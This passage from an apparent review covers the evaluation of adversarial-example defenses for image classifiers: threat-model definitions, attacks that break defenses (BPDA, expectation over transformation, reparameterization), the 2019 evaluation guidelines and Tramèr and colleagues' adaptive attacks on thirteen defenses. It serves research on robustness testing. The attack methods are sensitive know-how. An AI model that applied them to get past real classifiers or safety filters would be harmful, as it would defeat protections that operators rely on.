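The second and third experiments, which Guo and colleagues called black-box, reused the images from the first experiment on networks they had not been designed for. The fifth compared the transformations with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made for several models. Under the fast gradient sign method, that defense got 69% correct and the transformations at most 50%, because its developers had trained it on that attack. It did worse than the transformations against the other three attacks.

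Guo and colleagues argued that defenses built around a particular attack violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because an attacker can switch to a different attack. They also wanted their own defenses to remain effective when the attacker has information about the defense strategy. Yet the main result in their abstract is that their best defense eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks, and they define a gray-box attacker as one who has no information about the defense strategy.

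Athalye and colleagues then attacked the transformations with full knowledge of them, using approximate gradients where exact ones did not exist. The strongest defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy against changes of size 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. At that size, the new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and made the model output the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

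Athalye and colleagues counted this defense among those claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, and said that they tested each defense under its own threat model. Guo and colleagues were inconsistent about whether they made that claim. In their abstract and formal definitions, they mention only black-box and gray-box attackers, and in their overview of the experiments, they describe the fourth as gray-box. But when they report the fourth experiment, they call the setting white-box and say that the attacker knows the transformations. In their discussion, they also cite "white-box attacks" as evidence that randomness is crucial to a strong defense, and Athalye and colleagues quote from that sentence.

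The classification therefore fairly reflects a claim that Guo and colleagues made, though not consistently. Their evaluation was weakest in the fourth experiment. They ran the same four attacks as before and described no way to pass a gradient through quilting or total variation minimization, so their white-box attacker knew about these transformations but had no way to exploit them. They considered this difficulty a strength of the defense.

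Despite the collapse to 0%, the gray-box numbers are still valid measurements of the defense against attackers who do not know about the transformations. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues also reported that the defense might be stronger against an attacker without complete information about the exact quilting process. That would be a different threat model, with a more specific secret, and would need a separate test.

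### What papers mean by grey-box

Athalye and colleagues complained that researchers were using terms such as "grey-box" for several slightly different attackers. They listed what a defender might reveal or hide, without adding another definition. The list included the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the random values or their distribution, and the ability to send queries. They thought any convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

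Papers continued to use different and confusing definitions. *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) compared three from earlier papers by Guo and colleagues, Taran and colleagues, and Zheng and Hong. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey of detectors, used a fourth.

| Definition | The attacker knows | Hidden from the attacker |
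|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | the classifier's architecture and weights | the defense |
| Taran and colleagues | the architecture, the training and test data, the label for each input | the weights and the defense |
| Zheng and Hong | the architecture and the defense strategy | the weights of both classifier and defense |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | the training data | the classifier's architecture |

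Li and colleagues adopted Guo and colleagues' definition and called it a strong setting because the attacker has the weights. But Zheng and Hong's attacker, who has no weights, can design an attack for the defense, which Guo's attacker cannot do.

The ten-detector study shows how much this can matter. Its limited-knowledge attacker resembles Zheng and Hong's, and its unaware attacker matches Guo's. Against the detector with the eleventh label, the limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time and the unaware attacker less than 1%. The limited-knowledge attacker made larger changes to the images, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, a paper could report either result as the detector's robustness to a "grey-box" attacker.

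Aldahdooh and colleagues avoided part of the problem by rating the attacker's knowledge of the classifier and of the detector on separate scales. On those scales, the attacker that Guo and colleagues call gray-box has white-box knowledge of the classifier and zero knowledge of the defense. The same experiment can therefore be called a white-box test in one paper and a gray-box test in another.

Guo's definition of grey-box spread among papers on defenses that process the image before classifying it. Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, closely followed his experimental setup and his use of "grey-box" to mean an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defense. They also ran white-box tests, as did Zhang and Gao (2021) in *Countering Adversarial Examples*. Zhang and Gao's defense combines a modified JPEG compression with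 retraining on noisy images.

### Reasons for keeping the defense hidden

*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) contains the most explicit argument for testing a defense against attackers who do not know about it. The method tries to reconstruct an image from the features that a classifier has extracted. Adversarial changes disturb these features, so the reconstruction is poor and a detector rejects the image. If the reconstruction is close enough to the original, the classifier labels the reconstruction instead.

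Liu and colleagues defined a white-box attacker who knows all this, and noted that others call such an attack adaptive or defense-aware. But they mainly considered a gray-box attacker who has the unprotected model and does not know that a defense is in place. They argued that confidentiality and the way real software products are packaged make it hard for attackers to learn everything about a model and its defenses. They added that DAFAR's parts can be attached to a classifier or removed without affecting the classifier's performance, and they did not regard these parts as part of the threat model.

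Against this attacker, DAFAR caught every adversarial example made with the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, at all strengths, and rejected 0.16% of natural images. On CIFAR-10 it caught all of them at most strengths and rejected 3.49% of natural images. The paper also reports tests against three other attacks, including PGD, but none that took the reconstruction into account. Since every part of DAFAR is a neural network, an attacker with access to those parts could add the detector's score to the attack's objective, much as Carlini and Wagner did with Gong's detector.

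Li and colleagues also appealed to confidentiality, but to argue that a good defense should not need access to the target network's parameters, which may be commercially confidential. Their defense replaces each input with a new image, drawn by a small network that starts from new random weights every time. Even a white-box attacker cannot know those weights in advance because they do not exist yet, so it is legitimate to treat them as secret. But this does not justify hiding the fact that the system redraws its images.

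Folz and colleagues went further and proposed using the hidden defense as a decoy. Their defense is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, placed in front of the classifier. The defender lets the attacker compute gradients through both networks, then removes the autoencoder and runs the classifier alone, so the attacker's images target a system that is no longer running. But an attacker who learned of the swap could attack the undefended classifier directly.

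The argument from confidentiality is stronger than its brief statement in the DAFAR paper suggests. Many developers add private components to a publicly downloadable network, so their attackers would have the classifier's weights but not the defense. Many of these attackers may also run published tools without changing them, and a defense that stops those tools has practical value. A plug-in is also easier to replace than a whole model, so a company whose defense had leaked could install another. This partly meets Kerckhoffs's requirement that the secret be replaceable.

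But commercial confidentiality mostly protects weights and code, and Liu and colleagues published DAFAR's design. A company that used it would have to hide which published design it had chosen. If there were eight equally likely designs, the attacker's uncertainty would be only three bits by Shannon's measure, and the attacker could try to evade each design in turn. An attacker whose images are rejected can also tell that there is a detector.

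Installing a newly trained copy of the same detector would not help much either, just as it did not for spam filters, so a company whose design leaked would need a different one. For Metzen's detector, 84% of the images that fooled one copy also fooled another trained on different data. That rose to 98% when the attacker accepted 28% more distortion.

Confidentiality is a better reason to test against the limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the design but has neither the weights nor the training data. That attacker fits the situation Liu and colleagues described, and the test would have shown how much protection comes from keeping the weights and data confidential.

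Carlini and Wagner had helped make it seem acceptable to test against an unaware attacker by including one in their 2017 study. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who does not know about the defense, and called resistance to one an absolute bare minimum. They explained that the 2017 study had included this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. Carlini and Wagner regretted not saying so explicitly and discouraged others from citing the study to support such tests. In 2021, Liu and colleagues defined their gray-box attacker in words similar to those Carlini and Wagner had used for the unaware one.

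Testing with an unaware attacker has some use, so "no justification" is a little too strong. The test takes little effort, and a defense that fails it needs no further testing. It also gives a reasonable estimate of how a system will do against people who reuse old attacks, if the tester uses strong ones. But passing it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of performance against an aware attacker.

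Testing against an unaware attacker does not reliably rank defenses, either. Among the MNIST detectors, the eleventh label stopped 98.5% of the unaware attacker's attempts, while dropout stopped 75%. But dropout was harder for an aware attacker to beat, requiring about 80% more distortion, compared with about 10% more for the eleventh label.

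## 2018: white-box claims and weaker attacks at one conference

Nine research groups at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, argued without a formal proof that a defense or detector withstands white-box attackers. Athalye and colleagues tested each defense or detector within the limits its developers had set for the attacker. They left out two defenses with proofs and one whose developers claimed only black-box security.

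Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking in which the defense's design necessarily deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. The researchers got around six of these defenses completely and the seventh partially.

| Defense | What it does | Images | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each color value into a string of bits | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
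| Local intrinsic dimensionality | detects images by their distances to other images | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0%, later 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image toward more probable colors | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
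| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on attack images | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on attack images made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Most rows used the usual bound of $\epsilon = 8/255$, or 0.031. The bound was 0.015 for cascade adversarial training, and the attacks on Defense-GAN and on Guo and colleagues' input transformations used a small $\ell_2$ bound. The figures are for each defense alone, though some groups had also combined theirs with adversarial training.

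### Thermometer encoding and shattered gradients

Some defenses contain a step whose output stays the same under tiny changes to a pixel and jumps under larger ones, so the gradient that PGD follows is zero, undefined or misleading. Athalye and colleagues call these shattered gradients.

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, built a step of this kind into the input. With $l$ levels, a color value $v$ between 0 and 1 becomes a string of $l$ bits:

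$$\tau(v)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string stays the same if the pixel brightens to 0.69, but at 0.71 the seventh bit changes to 1. The encoding was meant to make the network respond less linearly to its input, since one theory was that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear.

Ordinary PGD cannot run on these strings, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that searches over the encoded values. They used it to train and test the network. On CIFAR-10 the network kept about 80% accuracy under this attack, compared with 50% for the best earlier result against a white-box attack. They also tried a transfer attack, using images made to attack an ordinary adversarially trained network, and accuracy fell to 67%.

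The 67% accuracy under the transfer attack should have raised doubts about the 80% under the white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including building a substitute model and attacking that, so a good white-box attack should never do worse than a transfer attack. For at least 13% of the test images, the transfer attack found adversarial versions and the white-box attack did not. The group's own results therefore already showed that robust accuracy was at most 67%.

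Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with a method they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and a backward pass, which traces the loss back to the pixels. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding they used

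$$\hat\tau(v)_k = \min\big(\max(v - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

For the pixel at 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives back the original bits. The paper has the entries rounded down, which must be a slip because it would make them all zero. The first six entries rise with $v$ at a slope of 1 and the others are flat, so the attack adds up the network's gradients for the first six bits and moves the pixel accordingly. This is crude because it ignores the seventh bit, the first to flip if the pixel brightens, but the errors matter little over many steps.

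The new attack reduced the network's accuracy from 80% to 30%. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The encoded network had trained only on images from the weaker attack and had not learned to resist stronger attacks. Buckman and colleagues had also measured 50% accuracy for the encoding without adversarial training. Under the new attack, that version fell to 1% at half the usual bound and to 0% at the full bound, no better than an undefended network.

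A different kind of shattering affected the detector that Xingjun Ma and colleagues based on local intrinsic dimensionality. The detector measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbors grow in the network's layers, and adversarial images tend to score higher than natural ones. Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high scores to its objective, but it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attributed the failure to the gradient, which accounts for distances to the current nearest neighbors but not for other images replacing them as the image changes.

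Instead of repairing this attack, they ignored the detector and generated images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these, compared with 98% of unaltered images. An unaware attacker could therefore defeat the detector by using a stronger attack, as with several of the ten detectors in 2017. Ma and colleagues told them privately that they had not intended the method as a defense.

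### Averaging over random values

Two of the defenses draw new random values for every image, which Carlini and colleagues accept as a legitimate secret. But an attacker may not need to know the values. If $t$ is a random transformation from a known distribution $T$, the attacker can aim to raise the average loss:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

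At each step, the attacker draws $k$ new transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. The gradient from a single draw, which Athalye and colleagues call a stochastic gradient, may point in a poor direction, but averaging cancels much of the noise. Some of the same researchers had developed this technique, called expectation over transformation, in 2017.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each image from 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a black square of 331, which allowed 12,528 patterns. They tested an attacker unaware of the randomization, one who prepared images for a single fixed pattern, and one who prepared them for 21 fixed patterns at once. They wrote that the strongest attack would consider all the patterns, but called this "computationally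 impossible" because fooling the model under so many patterns at once would take too long and might never converge.

The 21-pattern attacker reduced the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues drew patterns at random instead of listing them all, and reduced accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the defended network was wrong ten times out of ten. Every image also received the wrong label they had chosen for it. They achieved both results within a slightly smaller bound, about 8 color levels instead of 10.

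The original results suggested that 21 patterns were too few. One of the multi-step attacks had fitted its images to the 21 patterns used to prepare them, so Inception-v3 classified the images correctly only 0.6% of the time with those patterns but 62.9% of the time with newly drawn ones.

Xie and colleagues also combined the defense with an adversarially trained network and entered the combination in a 2017 competition, where it finished second among 107 defenses tested against 156 attacks. The organizers scored every defense on the same attack images, so the attacks were static.

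*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) puts the randomness inside the network. Each layer draws $r$ times from its units, with probabilities $p_j$ proportional to the size of their outputs, and switches off any unit it never draws. It divides each surviving unit's output by its chance of survival, $1-(1-p_j)^r$, to keep the average output unchanged. With 100 draws, a unit providing 2% of the layer's total output survives 87% of the time, and one providing 0.1% survives about 10% of the time.

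Athalye and colleagues criticized Dhillon and colleagues for testing this defense with only a single gradient step, and said that the gradient for one random draw is ineffective. The criticism was not quite fair, because Dhillon and colleagues had identified the average gradient as the attacker's best direction, and their single-step attack averaged 100 draws. They also ran a multi-step attack with 10 draws per step. But it moved one color level per step and took only as many steps as the bound allowed. At a bound of 4 levels, that meant four steps, far fewer than is usual for PGD.

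At that bound, the pruned network kept 76.7% accuracy. When Dhillon and colleagues made the attack images on the unpruned network and transferred them to the pruned one, its accuracy was only 50.8%. They explained that attacks on the pruned network were noisier and required much more computation. That explanation was sensible, but it was also a reason to distrust the 76.7% figure and run a longer attack with more draws.

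Athalye and colleagues reported that their attack, using 10 draws per step, reduced accuracy to 9% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at 0.031. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because dividing by a survival probability close to zero made the gradients explode.

In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), Guneet Dhillon and Nicholas Carlini reported that the 2018 study had attacked a faulty implementation of the defense, which made the pruning weaker than it should be. The 2018 attack is not effective against a correct implementation, but Dhillon and Carlini reduced accuracy to 0.1% by using BPDA in a new way.

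The defense did fail, but for two years the published evidence against it came from an attack on a different program. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only for the system it ran on. Two things made a mistake more likely. Dhillon's group had not released complete code when Athalye and colleagues wrote; only four of the nine groups had. Athalye and colleagues also thanked members of five of the seven groups whose work they broke for discussing their defenses, but nobody from Dhillon's.

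### Gradients that vanish in long computations

The two remaining defenses process each image through a long chain of calculations. Computing the gradient of the loss through this chain multiplies many factors together, so the gradient can vanish (shrink almost to zero) or explode (grow out of control).

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) observed that adversarial images have unusual combinations of colors. They used a network called PixelCNN, which predicts each color value from the ones before it. PixelDefend works through an image's color values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within 16 levels of the original. An unmodified classifier then labels the cleaned image.

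Song and colleagues said they considered only white-box attacks, defined as those with access to the classifier's weights. Their main tests attacked the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the defense would. Under the strongest of these attacks, an ordinarily trained network with PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy at the usual bound.

They also considered attacks on the whole system and gave three reasons to think successful ones were hard to find. First, the gradients vanished when they tried such an attack, and 100 attempts took about 10 hours on one graphics processor. Second, they had found the PixelCNN's probabilities hard to optimize by gradient descent. Third, they expected few changes to fool both the PixelCNN and the classifier, because the two were trained separately. They promised to release their code and invited others to attack the system.

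Only the last of these reasons concerns whether adversarial examples exist, and it is a conjecture. The others concern how hard it is to find them with one search method. When the gradients vanished, the attack returned each image unchanged, so it did not test the defense. Ten hours for 100 images is only six minutes per image. Athalye and colleagues argued that limiting the attacker's computation this way makes no sense, because a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

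They accepted the invitation and used the simplest form of BPDA. A cleaning step $g$ should change an image very little, so $g(x) \approx x$, and on the backward pass the attacker can pretend that it does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version and applies it to the uncleaned one. This reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. The attack was completely ineffective when Athalye and colleagues also left out the cleaning on the forward pass, which amounts to attacking the bare classifier, as Song and colleagues had done in their main tests. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

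*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) gave its attacker more knowledge than any other attacker described here. The defense uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. For each input $x$, the defense runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of 10 random starting points to find the $z$ that brings $G(z)$ closest to $x$. The classifier receives only $G(z)$. The attacker knows all of this, including the random starting points.

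But the attacks were standard: the fast gradient sign method, a version of it with a random start, and 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, accuracy stayed between 92% and 99%. Samangouei and colleagues argued that tracing gradients back through 200 steps takes too much computation to be practical, and that more steps make the defense more robust. Under the fast gradient sign method, one network's accuracy rose from 94.7% with 25 steps of the defense's search to 98.8% with 200. Part of this gain may come from better reconstruction, because a short search reconstructs even unaltered digits poorly. On those, another of their networks scored 92.7% with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200.

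An attacker can avoid the long chain by searching only among images that the defense would leave unchanged. This is called reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as $x' = h(z)$, where $h$ is easy to differentiate and $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself, and the attacker solves

$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong. The gradient now passes through the generator once instead of 200 times. The search found an adversarial example for every digit in under a minute, at 1.46 times the distance needed on the undefended classifier. A defense that always found the closest generated image would therefore offer almost no protection.

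The real Defense-GAN's search is inexact and often moves these images to other nearby pictures, so the attack fails. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%, their only partial success. Some of the remaining robustness thus comes from the search's inaccuracy, which is an odd thing to rely on because a developer would normally try to fix it.

### Signs that an attack is failing

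Several groups had evidence in their own results that their attacks were not working. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a competent white-box attack should not produce.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | the white-box attacker could have used it too | Defense-GAN on pictures of clothing: 48% accuracy under a transfer attack, 88% under a white-box attack |
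| One large step beats many small ones | many steps should search more thoroughly | Random resizing and padding: 32.8% after one step, 62.9% or more after many |
| An attack with no distance limit sometimes fails | with no limit, the attacker could replace the whole image | Local intrinsic dimensionality: no successes |
| A larger bound does not help the attacker | it includes every image that a smaller bound allows | A network trained on single-step attacks: 88% at 2 color levels, 91% at 8 |
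| Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | a gradient search should do better than chance | none in these papers |

The Defense-GAN comparison is especially clear because both attacks used the fast gradient sign method with the same bound on the same classifier. They differed only in whether the attacker computed gradients on the real system or on a substitute, and the real system's gradients were less useful for the attack. The random resizing comparison is less clear. Its multi-step attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, while its single-step attack uses the whole bound, and larger changes are more likely to survive resizing.

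The signs can reveal some failing attacks, but not all of them. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case of gradient masking. PixelDefend's main tests were flawed because the attack left out the defense, but this would be hard to detect from the signs, since the bare classifier's gradients worked well.

### Why adversarial training kept its claimed robustness

Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practiced it survived the study, and its 47% was the best result on CIFAR-10 at the usual bound. It looks for network weights $\theta$ that do well on the worst permitted version of each training image:

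$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B} L_\theta(x', y)\Big].$$

PGD approximates the inner maximum throughout training. The network has no jumps, random values or long loops to obstruct a gradient, and PGD finds adversarial examples for about half of the test images. Mądry and colleagues had also checked for all the warning signs in the table. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the network's accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

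Training on attack images does not guarantee this. Song and colleagues' comparisons included several adversarially trained networks. One trained on the fast gradient sign method kept 91% accuracy against that method at the usual bound, but 7% against a version of PGD. A network trained on the multi-step attack kept 32% against it. The first network had learned to resist a single large step. Thermometer encoding failed in a similar way after training on a weak attack.

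Several defenses with high reported scores collapsed when Athalye and colleagues tested them, but cascade adversarial training, from Taesik Na and colleagues, kept its claimed robustness, partly because the claim was modest. Na and colleagues had tested it with a strong optimization attack and reported 16% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.015$, where Mądry's method keeps more than 70%. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, confirming that the defense was weak and that its developers had measured it properly.

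Mądry's method also had limits. Other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and training on changes bounded by $\ell_\infty$ gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

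## 2019 to 2020: adaptive attacks become standard and thirteen defenses still fail

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines written by both attackers and defenders from the 2018 study. Carlini and Athalye had broken most of the ICLR defenses in that study. Their co-authors included Aleksander Mądry, whose adversarial training had withstood the attacks, and Ian Goodfellow, who had helped develop thermometer encoding, one of the broken defenses.

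### The 2019 guidelines

The guidelines follow Kerckhoffs's principle in assuming that the attacker knows the defense, but most of their advice is for developers who have already built one. People who have worked hard on a defense readily believe in it when the usual attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues write that these developers must switch their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to show that their own defense is ineffective. Attacks often fail only because of a fixable mistake in how someone ran them, so developers should find out why an attack failed before treating the failure as evidence that the defense works.

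Running published attacks with their default settings is not enough, even if those attacks are the best available, because other researchers tuned them on earlier defenses and they may well work badly on a new one. A defense has to withstand them, but Carlini and colleagues consider such tests "of very limited utility". They want developers to start from published attacks, ask what in the new defense might stop them, and change the attacks accordingly.

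They also provide a long checklist. Besides the warning signs from the 2018 study, it includes these checks:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not finished.
- Try an attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the final label. Both should do worse than a gradient attack on nearly every image.
- Do not test only with the attack that the defense trained on.
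- Run any newly invented attack on a defense that others have already broken, to confirm that the attack works.
- Release the code and the trained model.

The last request came from experience. The 2018 researchers had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them, and a faulty rebuild had spoiled their attack on stochastic activation pruning.

The first item on the checklist is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues expected some completely ineffective defenses to pass every check, and they noted that Mądry's method, one of the strongest known, did not.

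### How common adaptive tests became

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the share of defenses that their developers had tested against adaptive attacks. They put it at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They cite one earlier study for each of the first two figures. The third seems to rest on the defenses they examined themselves.

| Year | Estimate | Sample | How the researchers chose it |
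|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | close to zero | 10 detectors from 7 papers | the first papers to propose detectors |
| 2018 | one third | 9 defenses | all those at ICLR that claimed white-box robustness without a proof |
| 2020 | nearly all | 13 defenses | a selection from three conferences to illustrate different ideas |

The samples are small and nonrandom, and they cover different kinds of defense. The figures are also hard to reproduce from the studies. The first figure is plausible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* recommends testing against an attacker who knows about the detector, and reports that most of the papers it examined followed none of its recommendations.

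The figure of one third is more puzzling, because Athalye and colleagues never give it. At least four of the nine ICLR groups had designed an attack tailored to their own defense: the groups behind thermometer encoding, local intrinsic dimensionality, random resizing and Defense-GAN. One third is therefore too low unless some of these attacks were considered too weak to count, and neither study includes such a rule.

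Nine or ten of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 originally came with an adaptive evaluation, which is too few to call "nearly all". They report that three of the original papers contained no adaptive evaluation and that a fourth had no explicit one, though its code did approximate a difficult gradient. For two of the nine or ten, they describe only standard and transfer attacks. They describe an attack tailored to the defense in just seven cases.

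Surveys of the field offer little evidence to check this against. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) judged that most defense papers lacked rigorous evaluation because they used simple datasets, small models or single-step attacks, but it did not count adaptive tests. *Agentic AI Security* (2025) judged that most tests of defenses for AI agents are static, but it gave no count either.

The closest thing to a systematic count comes from a neighboring field. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that it misbehaves whenever a chosen trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, appears in the input. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, read 183 papers on defenses against backdoors, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. (In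 their introduction, they write that developers almost never test defenses against attackers who know about them, which contradicts their own count.)

Abad and colleagues do not break the 58% down by year, but their other figures allow an estimate of the minimum number of recent papers that did not consider an adaptive attacker. About 77 of the 183 papers did not consider one, and only 24 of the 183 date from before 2022. Even if all 24 were among the 77, that leaves about 53 from 2022 or later, a third of the papers from those years. Adaptive testing had therefore not become universal in that field, even if it had in research on adversarial examples.

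Adaptive tests were rare among the first detectors but common at leading conferences by 2020. Many developers overestimated their defenses, including some who had tested them adaptively. But nobody knows what share of all published evaluations were inadequate. The three studies covered mostly prominent work, which may be better tested than average, and researchers chose the thirteen defenses as instructive cases. The failure rate in these studies could therefore be higher or lower than the rate across all published defenses.

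### Thirteen defenses from three conferences

Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. All thirteen claimed white-box robustness. Each had to illustrate a concept clearly, and if two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they took only one. They reported results for every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop any that proved hard to break.

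They circumvented all thirteen within the limits the developers had set. Percentages in the table are robust accuracy unless otherwise noted. Most rows use CIFAR-10 and the usual bound of $8/255$.

| Defense | How it works | Earlier result | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds Are Odd | rejects images whose scores shift too much under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | none detected |
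| Generative classifiers | scores each label by how well it accounts for the image | above 0% even at $25/255$ | 1% |
| Robust sparse Fourier transform | compresses the image (MNIST) | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 changed pixels typically suffice |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | trains with a different loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
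| Ensemble diversity | trains several networks to differ (bound of 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | combines networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% at a bound of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | attacks often failed | attacks always succeed |
| Mixup Inference | mixes the image with others | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
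| Asymmetrical adversarial training | uses one detector per label (two versions) | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | tests the image with noise and with an attack | attacks succeeded 8.5% to 32% of the time | 0% |

The 2018 study had needed new techniques such as BPDA. This time existing tools were enough, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how researchers used them. Before publishing, they contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses and offered them the attack code or the adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen groups replied, and all twelve confirmed the results. Every group had released its defense code or supplied it on request, so disputes about whether an attack used the right version of a defense were less likely than in 2018.

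Tramèr and colleagues did not argue that the ideas behind the defenses were worthless. For example, the network inside ME-Net kept about 10% accuracy under attack by itself, without training on adversarial examples, while an ordinary network usually falls to zero.

### What the original attacks got wrong

Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise keeping attacks simple. All of their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A tester can usually find out why plain gradient descent on a single objective failed, whereas an attack that combines several objectives can fail for many reasons.

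In several cases the original attack left out part of the defense or focused too much on parts that hardly mattered. The original test of the sparse Fourier defense assumed an attacker unaware of it: adversarial images were made for the bare classifier, and compressing them restored the right label. Compression is easy to differentiate, so Tramèr and colleagues included it in the model and attacked the compression and classifier together. They needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for a network with no defense. The original claim of over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels should have raised suspicion, because changing 25 is enough to make people read some of the digits differently.

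The generative classifier combines three networks and adds up four terms to score each label. The original attacks tried to optimize the whole sum at once. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one term differed much between labels. Attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%, before they had addressed the defense's separate detector. They also found that the MNIST version gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time when they repeatedly submitted the same unaltered image, so an attacker could keep resubmitting an image until the model made a mistake.

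Other attacks used the wrong objective. The Odds Are Odd adds noise to an image and checks whether the scores for other labels rise too much relative to the score for the predicted one. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops as soon as an image is barely misclassified, so a little noise often changes the label back, which the check detects. PGD continues until the classifier is abnormally confident, and the check detects this too. The defense's developers had tried combining PGD with averaging over the noise, but the classifier was still overconfident on the resulting images.

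Tramèr and colleagues instead imitated a natural image. To make a picture of a cat pass as a dog, they took a real picture of a dog, $x_t$, and searched for an altered cat $x'$ that minimized

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the classifier's list of scores. An image with the same scores as an ordinary dog is neither too close to the boundary nor too confident. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged this new objective over the noise, it caught none, fewer than the share of natural images it rejects by mistake.

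Sometimes the original objective was fine and the attack just needed to run for longer. The developers of ensemble diversity had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the bound. Starting from the original image, a pixel can only just reach the edge of the permitted range if every step goes the same way. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
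| original settings | 48% |
| steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| three attempts per image | 7% |
| a different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
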